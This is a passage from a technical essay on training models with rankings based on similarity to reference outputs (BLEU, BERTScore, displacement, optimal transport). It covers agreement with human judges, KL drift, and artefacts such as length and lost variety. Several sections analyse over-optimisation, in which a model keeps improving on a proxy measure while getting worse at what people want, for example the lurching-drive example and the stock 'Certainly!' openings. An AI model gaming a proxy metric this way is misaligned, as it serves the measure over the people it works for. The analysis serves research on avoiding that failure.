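Part of BLEU's success may still come from length. Its brevity penalty lowers the score of any answer shorter than the reference, and Claude's references were on average 1.6 times as long as the answers. Against a 160-word reference, a 100-word answer keeps 55% of its score and an 80-word answer keeps 37%, so with equal word overlap the longer answer scores about 1.5 times as high. Length doesn't fully explain BLEU's success, though, because Chang and colleagues found that neither the penalty nor the overlap alone reached high agreement with human judgement.

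A sharper test would measure agreement only on the 35% of pairs in which users preferred the shorter answer. BLEU's overall agreement rate is consistent with anything from 26% to 100% agreement on those pairs. If a ranking disagrees with users on most of them, training on it will probably teach the model to write longer answers.

References that are much too long also lower the agreement rate. Gemini's were 4.5 times as long as the answers, and its agreement rate was lower than Claude's. Chang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.78 between the difference in length and the agreement rate. They suggest that a long reference leaves so many sequences unmatched that the informative matches have little effect. A designer could get some of the benefit of a better measure just by asking for references about as long as the model's answers.

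Agreement also varies by subject. On about 18,000 Arena pairs, with Claude's answers as references, BLEU came closest to the reward models in writing and code, and did poorly in mathematics and reasoning. Two correct solutions can use different notation, and one wrong digit barely reduces the overlap with the reference. The overall agreement rate can be high even when the labels in one subject are close to useless, so a designer should calculate it separately for each kind of task the model will be trained on.

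The "expert" references in this test came from language models, not human experts. These models were stronger than most of those that wrote the answers, and the result depends heavily on that strength. With references from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, BLEU did worse than always choosing the longer answer. The strong models had also been through preference training, so human preferences had already shaped the references. The test is good evidence that similarity to a strong chat model's answer predicts what users like, but weaker evidence that similarity to a doctor's or a lawyer's answer would, since experts often write tersely and may care about different things from the person asking.

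Arena pairs also differ from training pairs because the two answers usually come from different models, one of which may be much better. The two answers in a training pair come from the same model and tend to be more alike, so BLEU would probably agree with people less often on them.

It is unclear how far 74.2% is from the upper limit, because only one user judged each pair. Chang and colleagues report agreement between people only for a separate comparison of two of their trained models, in which two of the researchers judged 120 pairs of answers. On the 63 pairs where both had a clear preference, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.34. If each judge chose each model about equally often, they agreed on about 67% of those pairs, which would put the limit for any ranking between 67% and 79%. But the two models were about equally good, so the pairs were probably harder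 to judge than Arena's, and with only 63 pairs, the 67% has a margin of error of almost 12 points.

### Tests that share the ranking's assumptions

The traffic study has no comparison of this kind. To check their distance measure before training, Tian and Goel drew 128 simulations of each scene from the starting model and ranked them by distance from the recording. They then treated each set of 32 consecutively ranked simulations as the output of a different model, starting with those ranked 1 to 32, then 2 to 33, and so on. For each set, they plotted the benchmark's realism score against the average distance. Realism rose more steadily as transport distance fell than as displacement fell.

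This is limited evidence because the realism score is not independent of the distance. The two are calculated differently, but both use the same five features to measure closeness to the same recording, so a group of close simulations should score well even if people would find them odd.

A simple model shows how misleading such a check can be. Suppose people judge a drive by how good it is on the listed features and how good it is on everything else, and these two parts are independent with equal variance. A distance and a benchmark that both capture the listed part perfectly would agree with each other on every pair of drives, but each would agree with people on only 75% of pairs. If the unlisted part had three times the variance of the listed part, agreement with people would fall to 67%, while the distance and the benchmark would still agree on every pair.

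The comparison with displacement is not quite fair either, because displacement uses only positions, while the benchmark also rewards qualities such as clearance. The smoothness of the curves is less informative than it looks, because neighbouring groups share 31 of their 32 simulations, and at most four of the 97 groups share no simulations with one another. The test also uses averages over groups, whereas training relies on the order of individual simulations.

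The study did collect human rankings, in its timing experiment on 500 pairs. The five participants judged realism by their own driving experience.

| Road users in the scene | Average time to rank a pair (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 9.8 |
| 40 | 29.4 |
| 80 | 42.1 |

Tian and Goel report only the times, not how often participants chose the simulation that was closer to the recording. The whole method depends on that figure, and with 500 pairs they could have estimated it to within about 4 percentage points. If several people judged the same pairs, the data would also show how often they agree.

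The shortest times raise doubts about the rankings, because nobody can watch two eight-second scenes at normal speed in 0.7 seconds. The participants may have been looking at still pictures of the paths, or the timing may have started late. But a proper test would not take long. At 42.1 seconds per pair, one person could judge 500 of the most crowded scenes in under six hours, so checking a sample of the training data by hand is practical even though labelling all of it is not.

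In the robot-arm study, Luu and colleagues made a more independent check by comparing their labels with the order given by the simulator's reward. The labels come from camera images but the reward doesn't, so the two can disagree if the encoder misreads an image. Their agreement is therefore evidence that the labels track progress in the task.

However, the benchmark's designers wrote the reward, and no person judged the robot's behaviour. A robot that throws the can into the bin may get the same reward as one that puts it down gently. The check would also miss a preference such as pushing two objects together instead of one at a time, which the untuned encoders in Tian and colleagues' simulations failed to detect. In the real-robot trials with the cup, the fork and the bag, a person judged how the robots behaved after training. Those trials test the whole method at once, so a bad result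 could come from the labels, the training or the robot. Counting how often the user agreed with the 200 automatic rankings would have tested the labels alone.

### Driving plans rated by people

Human ratings of driving plans are available in a Waymo dataset, which Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *WOD-E2E*. It contains 4,021 short recordings of rare situations, such as a cyclist losing control or an animal on the road. In each recording, raters find the moment when the car has to make a decision. A motion model generates up to 64 plans for the next five seconds, and software reduces these to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. Raters choose three plans, at least one of them good, and score each from 0 to 10. A plan starts with 10 points and loses 2 for each fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficient driving. Raters can take off more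 when several faults occur together.

To score a new plan, the benchmark measures its distance from the three rated ones. Around each rated plan is a tolerance zone, inside which a new plan gets the same rating. Outside it, the score falls quickly:

$$s \times 0.1^{\,\max\left\{\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{long}}}{\tau_{\text{long}}},\, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right) - 1,\; 0\right\}}$$

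Here *s* is the rating, Δ is the distance between the new plan and the rated one along the road (long) or to the side (lat), and τ is the tolerance in that direction. At high speed, the tolerance is 4 metres along the road and 1 metre to the side after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five. For slow cars, the tolerances are half as large. The program keeps the new plan's best score against any of the three rated plans and averages the results at three and five seconds. No plan can score below 4. The average over all situations is the *rater feedback score*.

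Suppose a fast car is 2.7 metres to the side of a plan rated 10 after five seconds. That is 1.5 times the tolerance, so it scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2, against that plan. If it is also within the tolerance of a plan rated 6, it scores 6 overall.

The rater feedback score is therefore another distance from reference behaviour, with two improvements. It uses several references for each situation, and people have rated each one, so a plan that resembles a bad reference scores low. *AutoWorld* and the other traffic simulators described earlier use a different benchmark, but the rater feedback benchmark is also still in use. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports the score as the mean of eleven scores, one for each category of situation.

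The score is too coarse to check small differences between plans. In the parked van example, the human drives at 8 metres per second and leaves a gap of 1.2 metres. The sideways tolerance at that speed is 0.84 metres after three seconds. A plan with the same speed but a gap of 0.4 metres is 0.8 metres off, so it would get the human drive's full rating. Even if a rater had separately given the closer plan a 4, the program would keep the higher of the two scores.

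Xu, Lin and colleagues checked the score by confirming that it rose, from 7.14 to 7.39 in total, when they gave a model more relevant training data, more cameras and several attempts. They also looked at individual examples. They did not ask raters to judge the models' new plans directly, so it is unknown how often the score would rank a new pair of plans the way people do.

Human ratings can still help to judge whether displacement error is a good measure of driving. Xu, Lin and colleagues plotted displacement error against rater feedback score for 19 models submitted to the benchmark and found only a mild relationship. They call the correlation positive, which would mean that models with larger errors scored better, but they probably mean that the two measures tend to improve together. They conclude that a smaller error does not guarantee a better score.

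In a table of five models in *HERMES* (2026), the model with the smaller error after five seconds had the higher rater feedback score in seven of the ten possible pairs. Dream-VLA was in all three exceptions. For example, its error was larger than LightEMMA's (4.15 metres against 3.74), but its score was much higher (7.17 against 6.52). The table should be read with some caution, because it lists a model called AutoVLA at 6.94, while Waymo's paper lists it at 7.56.

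Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) found in *VL-DPO* that the two measures diverged during training. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can read images, pick the best of 12 sampled plans for each situation, and trained a motion model on the resulting 11 pairs per situation. They measured displacement error as the distance from the plan that raters scored highest, not from the recorded drive.

| Training | Rater feedback score | Displacement error (m) |
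|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.29 | 3.11 |
| Pairs chosen by Gemini | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Imitation of the top-rated plans | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Imitation, then pairs from human ratings | 8.01 | 2.67 |
| Imitation, then pairs chosen by Gemini | 8.16 | 2.88 |

In the second row, the plans moved 0.68 metres further from the top-rated plan but scored higher. The row with the best score also doesn't have the smallest error. This is partly because of how the measures work. Once a plan is inside a tolerance zone, moving it closer reduces the error but doesn't change the score. A plan that closely follows the second-best option, such as changing lanes instead of slowing down, can also be many metres from the top-rated one and still score 9. So the mismatch doesn't prove that people dislike plans close to the best one. In eight of the ten possible comparisons between rows, the row with the smaller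 error has the higher score.

On this evidence, displacement is a rough guide to what raters like, and it is more reliable for large differences than for small ones. The results are averages over whole models, so they do not show how often the plan with lower displacement is the better of two plans for the same situation, which is the comparison used in a preference pair.

That test would need no new labels, because Waymo published the ratings for the 479 situations in the validation set, together with the recorded drives. Each situation has three rated plans, which gives 1,437 pairs in total, minus any with equal ratings. For each pair, a program could check whether the plan closer to the recorded drive has the higher rating. Pairs from the same situation are not independent, but the margin of error should still be only a few percentage points.

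The data would limit the conclusions in two ways. Some of the recordings show a self-driving car, so some of the "expert" demonstrations would come from Waymo's software instead of a human driver. The dataset also has camera images instead of the positions of other road users, so it would be hard to calculate collisions and clearance, two of the features in Tian and Goel's distance.

### Extending a few human labels

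If the agreement rate is low, the human choices are still useful, because one can combine them with the distance so that a few judgements affect many pairs. Luu and Yoo, two of the researchers behind the robot-arm study, wrote *Video-based optimal transport for feedback-efficient offline preference-based reinforcement learning* (2026) with two others. Luu and colleagues list it among methods that first fit a reward model to preferences and then train on that reward. "Feedback-efficient" means the method needs fewer human labels.

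The van example shows how labels can be extended by distance. Suppose a metre of gap counts only as much as one metre per second of speed. That is too little, and it ranks the near-scrape B (11 metres per second, 0.4-metre gap) above the timid drive C (2 metres per second, 1.4-metre gap). A person compares only these two drives and prefers C. Two other drives, X and Y, have no human label.

| Drive | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Distance from the human drive | Distance from B | Distance from C |
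|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 8.8 |
| Y | 4 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 7.9 | 2.1 |

X ranks above Y because it is closer to the demonstration. But X closely resembles the drive that the person rejected, and Y closely resembles the one they preferred, so applying the person's choice to this pair puts Y above X. One judgement has now corrected the ranking of a second pair and could correct many similar pairs, although the weights are still wrong. For whole sequences, optimal transport or one of the other measures would supply the distances.

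With this approach, the distance only has to measure which samples resemble each other, not which of two different faults is worse. The human labels also include rejected behaviour, which is absent from demonstrations of good driving. In their robot experiments, Tian and colleagues used similar data to change the distance by tuning an encoder on human rankings, whereas this approach leaves the distance as it is.

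However, mistakes spread in the same way. If the person chose C by accident, Y and every drive like it would be wrongly favoured too. Labels also extend poorly to samples unlike any that a person has judged. A drive that mounts the pavement to avoid the van may be about equally far from B and C, so it is sensible to leave it out or ask a person to judge it.

Chang and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that similarity to a reference and human preference labels complement each other. They put BLEU and a reward model's scores on the same scale and averaged them. With a single reference written by Claude, the average matched users' preferences more often than either score alone, so the two scores' errors must have been partly different. But the reward model was trained on a large set of human preferences, so this doesn't show how well a few dozen labels would work.

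A simpler use of the choices is to find out how large a gap in distance has to be before it means anything. Sorting the judged pairs by their gap and calculating the agreement rate for each group might give 52% for the smallest gaps and 85% for the largest. A designer could then drop the pairs on which the ranking is little better than a coin toss, instead of guessing a threshold. More generally, one can fit a version of the Bradley-Terry formula to the choices:

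$$P(\text{a person prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(d_B - d_A)}}$$

Here *d* is each sample's distance from the demonstration, and β is a single number estimated from the human choices. If β is close to zero, the distance barely predicts what people prefer. If β is 0.5, a distance gap of 1 implies a 62% chance that a person prefers the closer sample, and a gap of 4 implies 88%. These probabilities restore some of the information lost when a program always orders a given pair the same way.

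The final agreement rate has to be measured on pairs that were not used to extend or calibrate the ranking. With 300 judged pairs, for example, a designer could use 100 for that purpose and keep 200 for the test, giving a margin of error of about 6 points.

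## What training on the ranking does to the model

Training on a ranking can make the model worse even if the ranking agrees with people on almost every pair of existing samples. Training makes high-ranking samples more common, so if the ranking overrates a kind of bad sample that is too rare to affect the agreement rate much, that kind can become the model's usual output.

Suppose a model produces three kinds of drive past the parked van. Half of its drives are good, at a distance of 2 from the human drive, and people rate them 8 out of 10. Another 49% are poor, at a distance of 8, and people rate them 4. The last 1% are lurching drives, in which the car brakes and accelerates violently. The program measures only average speed and smallest gap, which are almost the same in these drives as in the human one, so it puts them at a distance of 0.5, although people rate them 0. The ranking is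 wrong whenever it compares a lurching drive with one of another kind, but a test on 200 random pairs would include only about four lurching drives. Among random pairs of two different kinds, the ranking agrees with people 96% of the time.

Preference training aims to scale the model's starting probability for each output up or down according to the output's score. If the score is the negative of the distance, the scaling factor is e^(−*k* × distance), where a larger *k* favors high-scoring outputs more strongly.

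| *k* | Good | Poor | Lurching | Average distance | Average human rating | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 4.9 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 91.6% | 4.5% | 3.9% | 2.2 | 7.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 91.6% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 1.9 | 7.3 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 71.3% | 0.0% | 28.7% | 1.6 | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 35.7% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 1.0 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

At first, good drives replace poor ones, and both the distance and the ratings improve. Once the poor drives are gone, the distance can fall further only if lurching drives replace good ones. This is over-optimisation, in which the model keeps improving on the measure while getting worse at what the measure stands for. The distance falls in every row, so it doesn't show when the drives start getting worse. By the last row, the ranking is wrong about practically every pair of drives of different kinds, although neither the way distance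 is measured nor people's preferences have changed.

The last column shows how far the model has drifted from its starting point, measured as Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, a program draws outputs from the trained model, works out how many times more probable each has become, and averages the logarithms of those ratios:

$$\text{drift} = \text{average of } \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \text{ over outputs } y \text{ of the trained model}$$

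An unchanged model has a drift of 0. If every output the model now produces is twice as probable as before, the drift is log 2, or about 0.69. Drift measures how much the model has changed but doesn't show whether it has improved.

Many training methods penalise drift. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) subtracted a multiple of this log ratio from the reward when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They wanted to discourage the model from settling on a single kind of output, and to keep its outputs similar to those on which the reward model had learned to predict human choices. The second reason also applies to training on distances, because before training people can check the distances only on the starting model's samples.

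A larger α in the contrastive loss limits drift by bringing the loss close to zero sooner. Some drift continues because the loss still falls slightly as the probabilities of the two samples move further apart, so the amount of drift also depends on the length of training.

### Drift and the number of pairs

Tian and Goel varied the number of preference pairs and measured how far their traffic model drifted from its starting point. With an average of 0.5 pairs per scene, the model drifted and became less realistic. With more pairs, the same amount of drift produced better results, until further drift made them worse again. They suspect that the model over-optimised because too few pairs gave it incomplete information about which outputs rank higher.

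A model trained on few pairs can learn the wrong behaviour even if every label is right. Two simulations of a busy scene can differ in thousands of actions, most of which have nothing to do with why one ranks higher, and the model can lower its loss by learning these accidental differences. Over many pairs they tend to cancel out, leaving the differences that the ranking consistently favours. More pairs therefore help a model learn the ranking, including its mistakes. They would not have prevented the lurching drives, because there the ranking itself is wrong.

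The traffic curves provide little evidence about this second problem, because the realism score uses the same features as the distance. The fall in realism at high drift may instead have come from the model overfitting its training pairs or losing what it had learned by imitation.

A designer can tell the two problems apart by sampling from the trained model on new scenes. If its samples are farther from the recordings than the starting model's, the model has not learned the ranking properly, and more pairs may help. If they are closer but people like them less, the distance measure needs to change.

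### From ROUGE to BLEU

Over-optimisation is a familiar problem in summarisation, where researchers once commonly trained models to maximise ROUGE. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) examined ratings of 2,500 summaries and found that ROUGE could hardly identify the ones people liked, although earlier work had found that it ranked whole systems well. Models trained instead on a reward learned from human ratings wrote summaries that people rated higher than those of the best existing systems.

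Stiennon and colleagues optimised summaries for ROUGE and for a reward model trained on human choices. Quality peaked sooner and at a lower level with ROUGE. They also found that ROUGE agreed with people on about 57% of pairs from models trained only by imitation, but on only about 50%, the level of chance, for pairs from a model trained on human feedback. The better model probably made fewer of the mistakes that ROUGE can detect.

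The references were also a poor guide by then. They were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and raters gave only 23% of them the highest mark for overall quality, compared with 45% of the summaries from the larger model trained on human feedback. When a model's outputs are better than the references, making them more similar to the references is likely to lower their quality.

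In 2025, Chang and colleagues returned to the idea using BLEU, which they had found to agree with chat users nearly as often as large reward models do. They started with 50,000 requests with reference answers. People wrote 45% of those answers, and chat models wrote most of the rest. They kept the 5,000 requests on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. The model wrote eight answers to each request, and reinforcement learning made the answers with above-average BLEU scores more probable. GPT-4.1 mini judged the results on four chat benchmarks.

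| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Imitation of the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU as the reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved all three models, and on two of them it worked nearly as well as training with the reward model. Random rewards barely helped the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, so the gains came from what BLEU measures and not from reinforcement learning itself.

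Training on BLEU compares less favourably with imitation. One pass of imitation takes far fewer training steps than reinforcement learning on the same requests. When Chang and colleagues ran imitation for the same number of steps, 1,250, it beat training on BLEU by 1.2 points on the larger Qwen model and by 3.9 on the smaller one. On Llama, which had already imitated all 50,000 references before the experiment began, one more pass of imitation did best. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison of such different methods is strictly fair. The results show that a chat model can improve when trained on BLEU, but they don't show that it learns more than it would by imitating the same references for longer.

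Two researchers judged 120 pairs of answers, each pair containing one from the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B and one from the version trained with the reward model, without knowing which model wrote which. One researcher found the BLEU model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, the other in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so the second researcher preferred the reward model's version in 47.5% of pairs and may have preferred it more often than the BLEU model's. No person compared either model with the starting model, so the evidence that BLEU training improved the answers comes from GPT-4.1 mini's judgments.

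In a test of factual accuracy, a program split the answers into claims and searched the web for support. On three sets of questions, it found support for 63.9%, 84.9% and 49.4% of the claims from the model trained with BLEU, compared with 56.0%, 81.6% and 45.0% for the model trained with a reward model. The model trained by imitation fell between the two on the first set (57.2%) and came close to the BLEU model on the others (82.6% and 48.4%). BLEU may have helped because it rewards a model for matching the correct names and figures in a reference. The test did not check whether the claims answered the question.

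Training also led the models to begin many answers with stock openings that didn't come from the references. The BLEU-trained Qwen models began 27% (7B) and 52% (3B) of their answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references use the word this way. With the reward model, the most common opening of this kind was "Sure!". Chang and colleagues think reinforcement learning amplified a slight tendency left over from the models' original training. They removed these openings before the human comparison, so the comparison doesn't show whether people minded them.

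They credit their success to having stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms than earlier attempts, which had suffered from unstable training and poor output. They did not test how much each factor contributed.

### When similarity teaches nothing

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result with BERTScore in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. They tried to recover a short text from an activation, a list of numbers that a language model computes internally while reading the text. They first trained a decoder to reproduce texts from their activations, then had it write eight reconstructions of each text. Using BERTScore, they chose the reconstruction closest to the original as the preferred one and the farthest as the rejected one. The preferred reconstruction also had to match the original's names and numbers at least as well as the rejected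 one. They then trained the decoder on 18,295 such pairs in one round of direct preference training.

To measure how much content survived, another language model used each reconstruction to answer two questions, one about the general meaning and one about a detail. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| What ranked the reconstructions | BERTScore | General meaning | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
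| Nothing (starting model) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Judge's score for general meaning | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Judge's score for detail | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on pairs ranked by BERTScore left BERTScore almost unchanged and lowered the two content scores by 0.007 and 0.003. These drops are too small to be meaningful, since gains in a related experiment varied by about 0.01 between training runs. The pairs seem to have had no useful effect. Over-optimisation doesn't explain this result, because it would have raised BERTScore.

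Training with the judge's scores as labels improved content but lowered BERTScore. Part of that improvement may be specific to the judge, since the same model supplied the labels and scored the results. But detail also improved after training on pairs ranked only on general meaning, which suggests that the reconstructions did contain more of the original.

### What separates success from failure

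The choice of measure alone doesn't explain why similarity worked in one case and not in the other. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with BERTScore as the reward and with BLEU as the reward, using the same five references per request, and the model scored 44.2 both times. Training on pairs instead of rewards doesn't explain it either, because Shi and colleagues improved two chat models with pairs they had picked using BERTScore.

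The difference in task is a more likely explanation. Reconstructing a text depends on getting particular facts right, and the judge was told to give no credit for a wrong name or date. BERTScore is poor at detecting such errors and can give a high score to a sentence with the wrong day of the week. A chat answer that resembles a good reference is likely to share its layout, tone and level of detail, and a judge of chat answers may reward all of these. Testing this would require using the same measure and training method on both tasks.

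The choice of references also matters, and a stronger author doesn't always write more useful ones. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 requests with references from different sources.

| Source of the references | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Original dataset (people and chat models) | 45.3 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
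| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |
| No training | 34.3 |

Answers by a small Llama model were almost as useful as Claude's as demonstrations. Gemini had the highest Chatbot Arena rank of the group, but its answers were nearly useless, probably because of their length. They averaged 670 tokens, while training cut off the model's own answers at 512. The brevity penalty would have lowered the BLEU score of an answer that reached the limit by about a quarter, and that of a shorter answer by more. The model may therefore have learned to keep writing until the cutoff.

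The starting model also needs room to improve on the measure. When Chang and colleagues trained on the 1,000 requests where its BLEU scores were lowest, the benchmark average rose to 45.3. It reached 40.7 with 1,000 random requests and fell to 33.4, below the untrained model's average, with the 1,000 where BLEU was already highest. A lack of room might help explain the BERTScore result, since the decoder had already been trained to reproduce texts word for word. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Shi and colleagues' chat models had also been trained to imitate their references first and still improved.

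A ranking's agreement with people before training only roughly predicts the trained model's score, so an agreement test can rule out a bad ranking but is not precise enough to choose between good ones. Across the five models that supplied references, Chang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between BLEU's agreement rate and the trained model's score. They call this moderately strong, but with only five points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.9. Averaging BLEU with a reward model raised the agreement rate, but training on the average gave a score of 43.9, compared with 45.3 for BLEU alone and 44.1 for the reward model alone.

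### Artefacts to check for

Some faults are predictable from how a distance-based ranking works. The last column of the table shows whether the traffic, BLEU or activation experiments measured them.

| Artefact | Sign | Remedy | Measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers drift towards the references' length | Average length moves towards the references', and the new answers lose their advantage when people compare answers of equal length | Use references of the desired length, and pair samples of similar length | Partly |
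| Variety shrinks towards the recorded way | Samples for the same situation become more alike | Limit drift, or reward what each sample adds to a group | Only indirectly |
| Valid alternatives vanish | A strategy that people accept becomes rare | Use several references with the best match, and don't pair samples that follow different strategies | No |
| Features with small weights decay | Some features get worse while the total distance improves | Raise their weights, or reject samples below a minimum standard | Yes |
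| The measure rises while human ratings do not | People stop preferring the newer model's outputs | Collect human judgements during training, and stop at the peak | Not with human ratings |

**Length.** Chang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B's benchmark answers averaged 686 tokens after BLEU training, 947 after one pass of imitation and 554 after training with the reward model. They give no figure for the starting model, so these lengths don't show whether training made the answers longer or shorter. Stiennon and colleagues did more to separate length from quality. Their models had learned to write longer summaries, so they estimated how often people would prefer the summaries to the references at equal length. The preference rate fell by about 5 points, but the larger model still won about 65% of the time, so quality had improved too.

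**Variety.** Ranking by distance to a single recording favours average behaviour, even when the recordings vary. Suppose human speeds on a street are normally distributed with a mean of 8 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.5. A model that reproduces this variation exactly will differ from a random recording by 0.56 on average. A model that always drives at 8 will differ by 0.40, and if we compare one drive from each model, its drive will rank higher about 65% of the time. The ranking therefore trains the model to drop variation that real drivers show, which is a fault in a traffic simulator.

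Tian and Goel did not measure variety directly, but the displacement error of the closest simulation tends to rise when the simulations become more alike. This error rose slightly after training on their ranking. It rose much more, from 1.398 to between 1.483 and 1.581, when the distance used only collisions, speed or control effort. Simulations can also move away from the recording without becoming more alike, so the rise is only weak evidence of lost variety. Measuring the average distance between samples of the same scene before and after training would test this directly.

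Training on the ranking can nearly eliminate good strategies that the demonstrations don't show. Suppose a model passes a traffic island cleanly on the right in 20% of its samples and on the left in the rest, but the recorded demonstration shows only the left. If the right-hand pass is 4 units farther from the demonstration, training with *k* = 1 reduces its share to about 0.5%. This is hard to reverse, because even if someone adds a right-hand demonstration, a new set of 64 samples has only about a 25% chance of containing a right-hand pass that could be ranked first. Counting the strategies among the samples before training and again early on is therefore best. Chang and colleagues found no loss of quality on creative writing tasks, where the model trained with BLEU scored 66.7 and the one trained with a reward model scored 67.2. But that benchmark judged a single answer to each request,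 so it would not detect that a model had lost all but one way of writing a story.

In the traffic study, ranking by collisions alone made motion less realistic. Ranking by displacement lowered the realism score almost as much, from 0.417 to 0.393. Ranking by all five features hardly changed the score, so even the small weights on speed and control effort seem to have been enough to keep motion realistic. Zhao, He and colleagues found a similar trade-off in text. Ranking by general meaning alone lowered the match in names and numbers from 0.232 to 0.201. Giving that match 30% of the weight brought it back to 0.228 but lowered the score for general meaning from 0.363 to 0.344.

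The decay can be severe, as in their test on one-sentence patient summaries. The labels combined the judge's scores with the match in names and numbers, and they seldom depended on the patient's age or sex. After four rounds of training, the reconstructions conveyed the patient's complaint better (0.51, up from 0.38). But they gave the right sex in only 70% of cases, down from 96% and no better than answering without a reconstruction. The share that gave an age within two years of the correct one fell from 49% to 27%.

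The same training made a Llama-based decoder repetitive. Over four rounds, the share of outputs in which at least half the four-token sequences were repeats rose from 0.6% to 28.4%, while the judge's score for general meaning rose from 0.415 to 0.593. Zhao, He and colleagues consider some repetition tolerable if the output keeps the content, which is reasonable for their purpose, but a chat user would probably disagree. Nobody rated the outputs by hand, so the experiment doesn't show when people would have stopped preferring them.

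To find that point, a designer can save copies of the model at several levels of drift, ask people to compare each copy's outputs with the starting model's, and keep the copy that wins most often. People should also judge pairs in which both samples come from that copy, to measure again how often the ranking agrees with them. If agreement has fallen to about 50%, as it did for ROUGE, training on new pairs from the same ranking will not bring the model closer to what people want.
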